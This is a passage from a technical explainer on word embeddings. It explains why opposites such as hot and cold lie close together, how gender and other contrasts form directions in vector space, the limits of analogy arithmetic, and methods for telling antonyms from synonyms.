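(w_x + c_x) · (w_y + c_y) = w_x · w_y + c_x · c_y + w_x · c_y + c_x · w_y

The terms that multiply two word vectors or two context vectors reflect shared contexts, while those that multiply a word vector by a context vector reflect direct co-occurrence. Two words therefore score as similar if they occur in similar contexts, in each other's contexts, or both.

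A simplified case shows what this does to opposites. Suppose that all vectors have length 1, that both shared-context products equal a, and that both direct products equal b. Let r be the product of each word's own two vectors, which reflects how often the word appears near itself. The cosine of the sums is then

(a + b) / (1 + r)

In an invented example, a pair of opposites and a pair of synonyms both have a = 0.7 and r = 0.3, so the two pairs are equally close before the addition. If b is 0.5 for the opposites and 0.2 for the synonyms, adding the vectors raises the cosine of the opposites from 0.70 to 0.92 and lowers that of the synonyms to 0.69. Since opposites appear together more often than synonyms do, the addition should generally raise their cosine more. The size of the effect in real GloVe vectors is less certain, because their lengths vary and their products approximate log counts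 rather than PMI.

### Words as lists of attributes

Shared contexts explain why opposites are close, but not how close they should be. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues present a model that lets us calculate this in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025). They built it to explain why vector arithmetic can solve analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", but it applies to any two words that differ in one respect.

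The model describes each word by d attributes, such as feminine or masculine, royal or not royal, noun or adjective. Each word has the value +1 or −1 for each attribute. Every attribute has a strength s between 0 and 1 and affects co-occurrence independently of the others. If two words agree on an attribute, the model multiplies their expected rate of co-occurrence by 1 + s, and if they disagree, by 1 − s. For example, a strength of 0.5 gives factors of 1.5 and 0.5. The factors 1 + s and 1 − s apply when the attribute is balanced, meaning that half the words have each value.

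Taking logarithms turns the multiplied factors into a sum. If α_ik is the value of attribute k for word i, then

PMI(i, j) = constant + Σ γ_k · α_ik · α_jk

γ_k = ½ log [ (1 + s_k) / (1 − s_k) ]

Each product α_ik · α_jk is +1 if the two words agree on attribute k and −1 if they disagree. The weight γ_k measures how much that attribute matters.

The consequence for cosine similarity is worked out here from their model. Leave out the constant, which is the same for every pair of words and so cannot show which words are alike. The remaining sum is exactly the product of two vectors if each word's coordinates are √γ_k · α_ik. Squaring a coordinate removes its sign, so every word's vector has the same squared length, the total weight G = Σ γ_k. Two words that agree on everything have the product G. If they disagree only on attribute k, its contribution changes from +γ_k to −γ_k and the product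 falls to G − 2γ_k. Dividing by the squared length gives

cosine = 1 − 2 · γ_k / G

When two words differ on one attribute, their cosine is 1 minus twice that attribute's share of the total weight. If all attributes are equally important, the cosine is 0.75 with eight attributes and 0.90 with twenty. If the differing attribute carried 30% of the weight, the cosine would fall to 0.40. The cosine would be negative only if the attribute carried more than half the weight.

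Each attribute contributes to the cosine between two words, and these contributions add up, so the cosine is −1 only if the words disagree on every attribute. Korchinski and colleagues include a miniature vocabulary of *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen*, with only two attributes, royalty and gender. If the two attributes had equal weight, the cosine of *man* and *woman* would be 0, and *queen* would have the vector opposite to *man*. A word with the vector opposite to *hot* would have to reverse everything about *hot* that affects its neighbours. It would not be an adjective, it would not describe physical things, and it would rarely appear near *water*, *weather* and *soup*. *Cold* meets none of these conditions, because it is opposed to *hot* on one attribute and agrees with it on most of the rest.

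In an extended version of the model, an attribute can also be neutral for a word, as temperature is for *Tuesday*. This adds a direction that separates words with a definite value for the attribute from neutral ones. *Hot* and *cold* lie on the same side of it because both are about temperature, even though their values are opposite.

### Limits of the attribute model

Because every agreement raises the PMI, the model predicts that synonyms appear together more often than opposites do. Mohammad and colleagues found the reverse in real text. The model doesn't account for a writer's reasons for mentioning *hot* and *cold* in one sentence.

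This error may matter less than it seems to, because a word's vector depends on its co-occurrence with the whole vocabulary, and any single partner contributes little. Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia by setting the co-occurrence of the pairs that an analogy relates to zero, and analogy accuracy hardly fell. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the names of the months kept their circular arrangement at moderate numbers of dimensions after the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Neither test measured the cosines of opposites, but the same reasoning suggests that *hot* would lie near *cold* even if no sentence contained both.

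The model also assumes that each attribute acts independently and each word has one meaning. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that words with several senses, such as *bank*, complicate the statistics. The values 0.75 and 0.90 therefore illustrate how one difference can disappear among many similarities, but they are not predictions for particular words.

Having too few dimensions can bring opposites even closer together. The table of associations is a sum of patterns, each of which assigns one number to every word. According to Karkada and colleagues, when a model like Word2Vec cannot reproduce the whole table, training keeps the patterns that account for most of it. In the miniature vocabulary, one pattern is the same for all words, another separates royal from ordinary, and another separates male from female. If royalty has more weight than gender and the vectors have only two dimensions,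 *man* and *woman* receive the same vector. A third dimension separates them. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and gender affects the neighbours of many words, so its pattern is likely to survive. A contrast that affects only a few words, perhaps that between *concave* and *convex*, is more likely to be lost.

### Why synonyms can lie further apart

In the attribute model, perfect synonyms would have a cosine of 1, so no opposites could be closer. Real synonyms rarely match so completely, because the attributes that matter are those that affect which words appear near a word, and many of these have little to do with what it denotes.

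One of them is register, the degree of formality. *Buy* and *purchase* describe the same act, but people buy lunch and purchase equipment, and *purchase* appears in contracts where *buy* would look out of place. Words also differ in strength and in the range of things they can describe, and that range is why *scorching* did not appear with *drink*. If two synonyms differ on three of twenty equally weighted attributes, their cosine is 0.70, while opposites that differ on one have a cosine of 0.90. *Hot* and *cold* are both everyday words of similar generality, so they differ in few of these ways.

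Frequency also affects trained vectors, though it had no effect of its own on the cosines between rows of counts. GloVe gives small counts little weight, so it fits rare words less closely. PMI instead exaggerates rare events. Levy and colleagues explain that a rare context that occurs near a word even once will often receive a high PMI, so a word's strongest contexts are often extremely rare words that do not appear among the contexts of its synonyms. Word2Vec's training reduces this bias but does not necessarily eliminate it. Stanford NLP, the research group that publishes GloVe, notes on the project's page that the vectors show long-range trends as word frequency changes, and considers these unlikely to have a linguistic origin. The vectors of a common word and its rare synonym can therefore differ partly because one of the words is rare, whereas *hot* and *cold* are about equally common.

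None of this makes opposites closer than synonyms as a rule, and many synonyms, such as *tiny* and *small*, do lie close together.

### The neighbours of "small" and the size of the window

*Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (Ali, Sun and colleagues, 2019) lists the words closest to *small* in GloVe as the synonyms *tiny* and *little*, the opposites *large* and *big*, and the unrelated words *very* and *some*. *Large* and *big* are expected because they share contexts with *small*. *Very* and *some* are more surprising, since neither can replace *small* in "a small house". But both often appear near it, as in "very small" and "some small towns", and GloVe's sums include direct co-occurrence, which may explain their place on the list. Their high frequency could also be responsible.

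*Frog* has no obvious opposite, and its list looks different. Stanford NLP gives *frogs*, *toad*, *litoria*, *leptodactylidae*, *rana*, *lizard* and *eleutherodactylus*, most of which are frogs or scientific names for groups of frogs. A reader would find little wrong with this list, although the same method places *large* beside *small*.

The size of the window affects which words become neighbours. In "She blew on the hot soup", a window of two words on either side of *hot* includes *soup*, which fits *cold* equally well, but misses *blew*, the clue that the soup is hot. A window of five includes both. Narrow windows mostly capture a word's grammatical role and the things it describes, which opposites share, so they tend to place words that can replace each other close together. Wide windows capture more of the topic and tend to group words from the same situation, like *knife* and *cut*.

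A wider window does not reliably separate opposites, however. It includes more clues like *blew*, but also more sentences in which both opposites appear, which makes GloVe's summed vectors more similar. Both methods also give distant words less weight, so a wider window adds less than its size suggests. In a window of five, Word2Vec gives the fifth word a fifth of the weight of an adjacent word, and GloVe gives a word ten places away a tenth. On general tests, the window has a modest effect. When Levy and colleagues widened Word2Vec's window from two words to ten, its correlation with human ratings of how related words are rose from 0.675 to 0.700. Pennington and colleagues found that narrow windows helped GloVe with analogies about grammar and wide ones with analogies about meaning.

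A single measure of closeness cannot express both how two words are alike and how they are opposed, whatever context window is chosen. Stanford NLP illustrates this problem with *man* and *woman*. GloVe's developers therefore turned to the vector difference, *man* − *woman*, which has a direction as well as a length.

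## Gender and other contrasts as directions in the vector space

Two vectors can lie close together and still differ in an informative way. Subtracting the vector of *woman* from that of *man*, entry by entry, cancels what they share and leaves only their differences. The result is a vector, so one can compare its direction with that of other differences, such as *king* − *queen*.

Suppose that words had only three coordinates, with these invented values.

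| | adult human | royal | gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| woman | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| king | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| queen | 3 | 2 | −1 |

*Man* and *woman* are close, with a cosine of (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Their difference is (0, 0, 2), which lies entirely along the gender coordinate, and *king* − *queen* gives the same result. Real embeddings have no coordinate labelled "gender" because the contrast is spread across hundreds of coordinates, but subtraction works in the same way. The difference between close vectors need not be tiny. For two vectors of length 1, its length is √(2 − 2 · cosine), so at a cosine of 0.8 it is 0.63, more than half the length of either vector.

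A direction can also be used to place other words. Multiplying the vector of *nurse* by the difference *she* − *he* gives

nurse · (she − he) = nurse · she − nurse · he

If all vectors have length 1, this number is positive when *nurse* is closer to *she* and negative when it is closer to *he*. This is true however close *she* and *he* are to each other.

### A gender direction from ten pairs

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for a gender direction in 300-dimensional Word2Vec vectors trained on Google News articles. A single pair such as *man* and *woman* would be unreliable, since *man* is also an exclamation, a verb ("man the station") and a word for people of either sex, so they used ten pairs. To check the pairs, they asked American crowd workers for words that are male or female by definition, such as *waitress*,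 and for words with a stereotypical gender, such as *sewing* and *football*. For each kind, they kept the 50 male and 50 female words that workers suggested most often, then counted how many of these 100 words lay closer to the expected member of each pair, where guessing would give 50%.

| Pair | Words gendered by definition | Words gendered by stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| she, he | 92% | 89% |
| her, his | 84% | 87% |
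| woman, man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary, John | 75% | 87% |
| herself, himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter, son | 93% | 91% |
| mother, father | 91% | 85% |
| gal, guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl, boy | 90% | 86% |
| female, male | 84% | 75% |

Next they scaled each of the ten differences to length 1 and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in a set of vectors, then the next best direction at right angles to it, and so on. The first component explained most of the variance and far more than any other, whereas with ten random vectors the share would decline only gradually from one component to the next. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this first component, which captures what the pairs have in common, as the gender direction. No single pair matches it exactly. The ten differences were not parallel, which they attribute to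 the words' other senses, the different stereotypes attached to each pair, and chance variation in the counts.

English suits this method because it has many pairs of nouns that differ mainly in gender, and their other differences tend to average out. It also has *he* and *she*, which are very common and often appear near nouns for people. *Woman*, *queen* and *aunt* all often appear near *she* and *her*, so training moves all three towards the context vectors of those pronouns. Temperature has no equivalent words. *Oven* and *ice* help to separate *hot* from *cold*, but they don't appear near every word for something hot or cold.

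The gender direction also reflects more than direct co-occurrence. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that *male nurse* is several times more frequent than *female nurse*, presumably because people tend to mention a nurse's sex when they find it unexpected. If we only counted how often *nurse* appears beside *male* and *female*, it would therefore count as a male word. But its vector depends on all the words that appear near it, and is closer to the vector for *female*.

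### Definition and stereotype on the same line

In the table of ten pairs, the two columns are nearly equal. The difference that separates words like *waitress* from their male counterparts also separates *sewing* from *football*, although nothing in the meaning of *football* excludes women. When Bolukbasi and colleagues placed occupations on the line from *she* to *he*, *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were at the *she* end and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* were at the *he* end. These positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is. The positions in Word2Vec and in GloVe vectors trained on web pages correlated at 0.81, so they do not depend much on the training method.

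The gender associations of occupations may partly reflect who does which job. *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (Arseniev-Koehler, 2021) cites a study by Garg and colleagues in which these associations correlated at about 0.9 with the proportion of women in each occupation. A word's position on the gender direction therefore combines the word's meaning, people's assumptions and facts about the world, and that position alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

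Most occupation words also have only a small gender component. Across 327 of them, the average absolute cosine with the gender direction was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for two random directions in 300 dimensions. Even *male* and *female* both fell on the female side of zero, with *female* further out, so the direction orders the two words correctly but its zero point does not mark neutrality. Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that *male* falls there because of phrases like *male nurse*.

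The gender direction does not capture all the gender information in word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed reducing bias by subtracting each gender-neutral word's component along this direction. *Rotate King to get Queen* (Ethayarajh, 2019) notes that later researchers could still recover gender associations from vectors treated this way.

### King minus man plus woman

If *man* − *woman* equals *king* − *queen*, then rearranging gives *king* − *man* + *woman* = *queen*. With the invented coordinates,

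(3, 2, 1) − (3, 0, 1) + (3, 0, −1) = (3, 2, −1)

which is exactly the vector of *queen*. In a real embedding the sum lands between words, and the program returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine with it.

In Word2Vec's ideal case, the difference between two word vectors depends only on how much more likely each context word is beside one than beside the other. The match is therefore exact if, for every context word c,

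P(c | king) / P(c | queen) = P(c | man) / P(c | woman)

This is plausible when c is *she* or *beard*. It fails when c is *album*, because *queen* is also the name of a band. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) gives this example. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that exact analogies require strict conditions of this kind, and found that arithmetic on Word2Vec vectors trained on Wikipedia can't solve most analogies between countries and their currencies.

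The equation does not require *king* and *queen* ever to appear together. Korchinski and colleagues credit this finding to Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), who removed the word pairs of a whole relation from the training text, so that *man* never appeared with *woman*, or *actor* with *actress*. The analogies survived. The attribute model explains why the removal has so little effect. With eight yes-or-no attributes, there are 256 possible words and 65,536 entries in the table of associations. Only 256 of those entries, or 0.4%, relate a word to its counterpart of the other gender. The rest still record that *king* goes with *he* and *queen* with *she*.

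### When closeness supplies the answer

For an analogy such as *king* − *man* + *woman*, the program normally excludes those three words from its possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested what happens without this rule, using 14 relations and Word2Vec vectors trained on Wikipedia and web pages. The word nearest to the result was the starting word, the equivalent of *king*, in 93% of cases and the equivalent of *woman* in another 5%. When the program excludes these words, it often returns the nearest remaining neighbour of *king*, which may well be *queen* whatever was added or subtracted.

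The invented coordinates have the same weakness. The nearest neighbour of *king* is *queen*, with a cosine of 0.86, against 0.85 for *man* and 0.68 for *woman*. A program that simply returned the nearest neighbour of *king* would therefore get the right answer without using *man* or *woman*.

Linzen found that, for singular and plural nouns, returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word was right 70% of the time. Moving in the opposite direction from the one the example pair indicated was still right 45% of the time. Over all questions, however, the full method, which uses the direction, scored 60% with a window of five words, while the nearest neighbour alone scored 24%. The direction therefore contributed a good deal, but less than the 60% score suggests. The full method's advantage over the nearest neighbour shrank from 42 points with a window of two words to 33 points with a window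 of ten.

Accuracy also depended on the direction of the question. If capitals and countries differed by a constant vector, going from country to capital would be as easy as going from capital to country, but reversing the questions lowered accuracy for common capitals from 90% to 53%.

Rogers and colleagues explain these results by the length of the difference between the word vectors. *Man* and *woman* combine with many of the same verbs, such as *sit*, *sleep* and *drink*, so the difference between their vectors is small, and adding it to the vector for *king* hardly changes it. Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy fell in both GloVe and Word2Vec when the answer was further from the starting word. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a 2025 survey, still lists this dependence on closeness among the method's main problems.

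Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, accept the dependence but reject the explanation. They found that the differences are about as long as the word vectors themselves. And if *queen* − *king* is long enough to lead from one word to the other, *woman* − *man*, which is about equally long, should be too. Their own explanation is that the differences are not parallel enough. Writing a for *woman* − *man* and b for *queen* − *king*, they split the product that decides the answer into three terms:

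(king + a) · queen = king · queen + a · b + a · king

The first term is large when *king* and *queen* are similar. Only the second term measures whether the two differences agree. The third is the same for every candidate answer. With the invented coordinates, the terms are 12, 4 and −2, so the similarity term is the largest even though the differences are parallel. In real Word2Vec vectors, Fournier and colleagues found that the first term was large compared with the others for the relations they tested. The second was positive on average for every relation, but almost always smaller than the first.

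Their analysis also leads to a simple condition. Suppose that all word vectors have length 1 and that a and b have the same length L. The sum is closer to *queen* than to *king* if (king + a) · b is positive. Because *king* · b equals −L²/2 and a · b equals L² times the cosine of the angle between a and b, this happens only if

cos(a, b) > ½

The two differences must therefore lie within 60 degrees of each other, however short they are. In practice their cosines are usually small, so the program returns *king* unless the rules exclude it. Closeness still matters because it makes the right answer the likely result once *king* is excluded.

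An embedding can fail this test and still contain the direction. Fournier and colleagues compared the vector differences within correctly matched pairs of words with those within shuffled pairs, such as France with Beijing and China with Paris. If the vectors encode only two groups, countries and capitals, shuffling should make no difference. In several standard embeddings, the differences were more nearly parallel for the correct pairs than for the shuffled ones. The vectors encode regular relations, but too weakly for the arithmetic to work by itself.

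The same rule affects the best-known examples of bias. A program completing the analogy "*man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to ..." cannot return *computer programmer*, even if that is the nearest vector. The result *homemaker* is therefore weaker evidence of a stereotype than the positions of occupations on the line between *she* and *he*, which are measured without excluding any words.

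### Antonyms in the Bigger Analogy Test Set

Fournier and colleagues took their relations from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) introduced in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, including binary antonyms like *up* and *down* and gradable antonyms like *clean* and *dirty*. Gladkova and colleagues tested 1,000-dimensional vectors that they made by compressing a matrix of PMI values. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for different window sizes, measured in words on either side.

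| Relation | 2 words | 3 words | 5 words | 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary antonyms | 32 | 33 | 28 | 24 |
| Male and female | 20 | 25 | 25 | 21 |
| Gradable antonyms | 15 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| Exact synonyms | 19 | 16 | 12 | 6 |

With a window of three words, binary antonyms scored 33%, the best result among the ten relations of dictionary meaning. They even scored higher than male and female words, for which there is good evidence of a shared direction. This is more likely because a word's opposite is often among its nearest neighbours than because antonymy has a still clearer direction. A program that starts from *good* and moves a short way in almost any direction may well return *bad*. Gladkova and colleagues make a similar point when they say that the choice should be "most obvious" for this relation. They did not report how often the nearest neighbour alone would have been right,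 so it is unclear how much of the 33% is due to closeness.

Synonyms scored lower even though the test accepts several answers when a word has them. This fits the earlier finding that synonyms are often no closer than opposites, but other causes are possible. For example, a word may have many near-synonyms that are missing from the list of accepted answers, while it usually has only one or two familiar opposites.

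The scores also depend heavily on the vectors and the method. Ethayarajh averaged the differences over all the gender pairs in an older test set and added that average to each starting word. With GloVe vectors, this method found the right partner for 91% of the words, compared with the 25% for male and female words in BATS. His figure is somewhat inflated because the average included the pairs he was testing and the older set consists largely of common family words.

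### Why antonymy has no direction of its own

*Hot* and *cold* differ in temperature, while *heavy* and *light* differ in weight, so there is no reason for *hot* − *cold* to point the same way as *heavy* − *light*. In the attribute model, the two differences are at right angles, but the analogy works only if they are within 60 degrees of each other. The difference between *hot* and *cold* therefore doesn't help in getting from *heavy* to *light*.

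The order of subtraction is a further problem. For gender, one can always subtract the female word from the male one, but antonyms in general have no such rule. If one pair is *hot* − *cold*, the next could equally be *heavy* − *light* or *light* − *heavy*, so an average over many pairs does not point consistently towards one kind of word.

Opposites formed with *un-* should be the easiest case, because the prefix fixes the order of the words in each pair and has roughly the same meaning each time. Ethayarajh's averaged difference found the right partner, such as *unacceptable* for *acceptable*, in only 52% of these pairs. A rotation of the whole space, possibly combined with a reflection, found 62%. Both methods found 91% for the gender pairs, so gender can be represented either as a step in one direction or as a rotation.

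Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) tested averaging on BATS in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*. With GloVe vectors, it raised accuracy from 31.5% to 44.8% on the group of relations that includes male and female, but only from 10.9% to 13.0% on the group that includes antonyms and synonyms. They also tried a classifier that learns what the answers have in common, then chooses the candidate most similar to the starting word. This works for gender, where all the answers are words for females. Antonym answers such as *down*, *dirty* and *cold* have little in common except that each is the opposite of something, and the classifier reached only 16.8% on the second group.

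These group averages cover ten relations each, so they provide little evidence about antonyms in particular. They are consistent with the view that one antonym pair doesn't help much in predicting others unless the pairs share a dimension. *Good* − *bad* and *great* − *awful* share one, so averaging them makes sense.

### Placing words on a scale between opposites

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built 28 axes in this way, including *kind* to *cruel* and *foolish* to *wise*. They used the fixed vectors a transformer starts with, from three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. For each axis, they chose ten pairs of opposites that express nearly the same contrast, subtracted one word's vector from the other's, scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged the ten. A word's position on the axis was the cosine between its vector and this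 average.

Kozlowski and colleagues compared the positions of 301 words with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, in which about 24 people rated each word on each scale. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the axis. At 0.7, position accounts for about half of the variation in people's ratings, and at 0.3 for only 9%. Some of the unexplained variation arises because people disagree about things like how kind the word *winter* is. The range might have been wider if the researchers had used all 40 of the survey's scales. They dropped 12 because some duplicated others, some had ratings that varied too much, and some had too few usable pairs of opposites. They found similar but somewhat weaker patterns in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models.

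The axes were related to one another, and many pairs had cosines of 0.1 to 0.3. Three components accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation in the words' positions on all 28 axes, compared with about 11% if the axes had been unrelated. The strongest component ran from bad to good. Human ratings have a similar structure. People who call something soft also tend to call it kind. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the correlations between axes closely followed those in the survey (correlation of 0.82).

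Kozlowski and colleagues then tested whether this overlap affects a model's answers. They moved a word's vector along one axis, by about a third of its length, and asked the model about a different axis. For example, moving *winter* towards *beautiful* made the model more likely to associate it with *kind* than with *cruel*. The more closely two axes were aligned, the larger the side effect, which reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned axes in the smallest model.

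The overlap between directions seems to carry real information about how people use these words, because a standard transformation that makes the directions less correlated lowered the average agreement with human ratings by about 20%. The overlap also limits what we can conclude from a good correlation with those ratings. A word's position on the axis from *kind* to *cruel* reflects both kindness and general approval, and approval alone would probably predict the kindness ratings to some extent.

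Arseniev-Koehler reports that positions on a gender axis match human ratings especially well, while the match for race is much weaker, and suggests that gender may be an outlier. She also questions the assumption behind every such axis, that moving towards one end means moving away from the other. This suits *hot* and *cold*, but a text can describe someone as both highly masculine and highly feminine. A single axis would place that person in the middle, beside someone described as neither.

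### Grammatical gender

English may also be a favourable language, because it has almost no grammatical gender. In Spanish, the word for "sun" is masculine and the word for "moon" is feminine. In German the genders are reversed, so *der* appears before the words for "man" and "moon", and *die* before those for "woman" and "sun". A program that learns from neighbouring words will therefore place "moon" a little closer to "man" in German and to "woman" in Spanish.

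McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, tested whether Word2Vec vectors trained on film and television subtitles place masculine nouns for objects closer to words like "male" and "boy", and feminine nouns closer to "female" and "girl". The effect size was 1.9 in both German and Spanish. The stereotype that links men with careers and women with family was not statistically significant in either language, with an effect size of 0.85 in German. In English its effect size was 1.6. The collections were small, at under three million words per language, and more text might weaken the influence of articles by supplying more evidence about what each noun means.

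McCurdy and Serbetçi then replaced every word with its dictionary form, so that *der* and *die* became the same word. This removed most of the association between grammatical gender and sex. In English, the procedure also turned *she* into *he*, and the link between men and careers weakened. This is some evidence that pronouns help produce the gender direction, although the procedure also changed many other words. Deleting the markers of grammatical gender can therefore also delete some of the evidence that separates *man* from *woman*.

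## Detecting antonyms from ordinary word vectors

No single direction in the vector space represents antonymy, but the vectors of two opposites might still differ in a way that the vectors of two synonyms do not. If a program can tell opposites from synonyms using only vectors trained on text, those vectors contain information that cosine similarity misses. The earliest attempts still used cosine similarity or a related measure, but compared contexts more selectively.

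### Choosing and ranking contexts

In the invented table of counts, the *oven* and *ice* columns separated *hot* from *cold*, but picking them out required knowing what the words mean. Scheible and colleagues looked for a general rule for choosing useful contexts. They expected nouns to be the least useful, because *unhappy*, *sad* and *happy* all describe men, women and children. They expected verbs to be more useful, because unhappy and sad people cry and moan, while happy people smile and laugh.

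They tested this on German adjectives, using 97 pairs of synonyms and 97 pairs of opposites that crowd workers had rated as strong examples. From 880 million words of web text, they built separate vectors for each adjective from the nouns, verbs, adverbs and other adjectives within five words of it. They classed a pair as synonyms if its cosine was above a cut-off. With verb contexts and a cut-off of 0.119, this rule was right for 66.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Noun contexts did no better than guessing. Synonyms had higher cosines than opposites here, the reverse of what Mohammad and colleagues found in English.

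In a second test, the program compared a word's synonym with its opposite, such as *niedlich* ("cute") and *sauer* ("sour") for *süß* ("sweet"). Accuracy reached 70.6% with vectors built from verb contexts, using only passages where the adjectives described nouns that both can describe. This test is easier because one candidate is known to be a synonym and the other an opposite. The method is also not fully unsupervised, since a decision tree learned the cut-off from labelled pairs, and Scheible and colleagues reported the best of several classifiers and similarity measures. But the labels supplied little more than the cut-off, so most of the information came from the text.

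Santus, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *When Similarity Becomes Opposition*, used no labels at all. Their method ranks each word's contexts by strength of association and keeps the top 50 to 250. It then adds up a score for every context c that words x and y share:

overlap(x, y) = Σ 1 / min(rank of c for x, rank of c for y)

A low overlap suggests that two words are opposites. Among their 16 strongest contexts, *fall* and its near-synonym *lower* share *price* (7th and 8th) and *rate* (16th and 7th), so their overlap is 1/7 + 1/7, or 0.29. *Fall* and its opposite *raise* share none. But the method fails for the opposites *raise* and *lower*, which share *level* (13th and 3rd) and *standard* (9th and 13th). Their overlap is 1/3 + 1/9, or 0.44, which is higher than that of *fall* and *lower*. One reason may be that *raise* and *lower* both take a direct object, while *fall* does not.

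The method ranked 4,735 pairs of synonyms and opposites with an average precision of 0.61, where 1 would mean that all the opposites came first. Random order scored 0.55 and cosine similarity 0.50. When Santus and colleagues added other kinds of related words, the method also gave high scores to pairs like *violin* and *instrument*. A small overlap between two words' strongest contexts is therefore a weak sign that they are opposites, and can also indicate a looser relation.

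### The antonym-synonym classification task

Most later researchers trained classifiers on labelled pairs instead. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu released the standard dataset in 2017 with a system called AntSynNET. It contains 15,632 pairs of adjectives, nouns and verbs, half opposites and half synonyms, drawn from WordNet and the online dictionary Wordnik. According to *Unraveling Antonym's Word Vectors through a Siamese-like Network* (Etcheverry and Wonsever, 2019), the dataset's creators removed pairs that matched fewer than five patterns in a text collection. The dataset therefore favours words that people use together.

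Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision P (the proportion of pairs labelled as opposites that really are) with recall R (the proportion of opposites that the program finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On this dataset, a program that labels every pair as opposites has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. An F1 of 0.67 therefore doesn't show that a program can detect opposites, although an accuracy of 0.67 would be better than guessing.

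AntSynNET relies mainly on sentences that contain both words. A neural network reads the words and grammatical links that connect the pair in each sentence. Cao and colleagues found that opposites share sentences more often than other related words do, so the network has plenty of material. Its F1 averaged 0.80 across the three word classes, and adding GloVe vectors lowered it to 0.79. Later systems did better with vectors alone, which suggests that vectors do contain useful information about opposition.

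### Why a linear classifier on the difference fails

The most obvious approach is to subtract one vector from the other and train a linear classifier on the result. If d is the difference u − v, the classifier computes a score a · d + c, with learned weights a and a learned constant c, and labels the pair as opposites if the score is positive. Swapping the two words turns d into −d, but *cold* and *hot* are opposites just as *hot* and *cold* are. The classifier therefore has to give the right answer in both orders:

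- For opposites, a · d + c > 0 and −a · d + c > 0. Adding the two gives c > 0.
- For synonyms, a · d + c < 0 and −a · d + c < 0. Adding the two gives c < 0.

No linear classifier can correctly label even one pair of opposites and one pair of synonyms in both orders, because its constant term would have to be both positive and negative.

Logistic regression, the usual linear method, does worse. If the training data includes every pair in both orders, the weights a and −a fit it equally well. Because the training loss is convex, it is lowest at a = 0, where the classifier's output doesn't depend on the words. Real datasets mostly list each pair once, in a fairly arbitrary order, so accuracy should be close to 0.5. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, tested logistic regression on five sets of vectors and two divisions of the data, and accuracy was always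 between 0.47 and 0.52.

The same symmetry rules out representing antonymy as a fixed offset r from one word to the other. Ali and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that *hot* + r = *cold* and *cold* + r = *hot* can both hold only if r is zero. These arguments concern the form of the classifier, and the vectors may still contain information about which words are opposites.

### Inputs that ignore the order of the words

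One remedy is to give the classifier numbers that stay the same when the two words are swapped. Suppose *hot* is (1, 0) and *cold* is (−1, 0), where the first coordinate is temperature and the second is weight. The difference is (2, 0) or (−2, 0), depending on the order, but the absolute difference is always (2, 0). Multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate gives (−1, 0) in either order, and the first coordinate is negative because the words lie on opposite sides of zero. A linear classifier could use either the absolute difference or the product.

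Another remedy is a nonlinear classifier. A small neural network can compute |x| as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), so it can learn to treat d and −d alike. Luisto trained such a network and got an accuracy of 0.81 on the same Word2Vec differences for which logistic regression had got 0.50.

Real vectors have no temperature coordinate, and synonyms differ too, so a model has to learn which differences distinguish antonyms. In *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020) trained a network to convert each word vector into one with fewer coordinates. Three copies of the network with identical weights process a word, one of its synonyms and one of its antonyms. Training moves the word's output closer to the synonym's and further from the antonym's. The resulting function, called a contrasting map, can convert the vector of any word, including words not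 used in training.

To test this, Samenko and colleagues split their pairs into 65,292 for training and 14,788 for testing, with no word in both sets. They trained one classifier made of decision trees on the original vectors and another on the converted ones.

| Vectors | Accuracy with original vectors | Accuracy with converted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| GloVe (Wikipedia) | 0.65 | 0.75 |
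| GloVe (Google News) | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| fastText | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The map receives only a test word's original vector, so whatever separates the test pairs must already be in those vectors. FastText can also use spelling, which may explain part of its lead, since a prefix like *un-* is a direct clue. Samenko and colleagues don't report what proportion of the test pairs were synonyms, so the accuracy of guessing is unclear, but the improvement from 0.73 to 0.88 doesn't depend on it.

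Some of the apparent errors came from wrong labels in the test data. The map placed *mother* and *father* far apart, though the test data listed them as synonyms, and placed *cable* and *hawser* (a thick rope) close together, though the test data listed them as antonyms. Other errors were real, such as placing *ceiling* close to *floor*.

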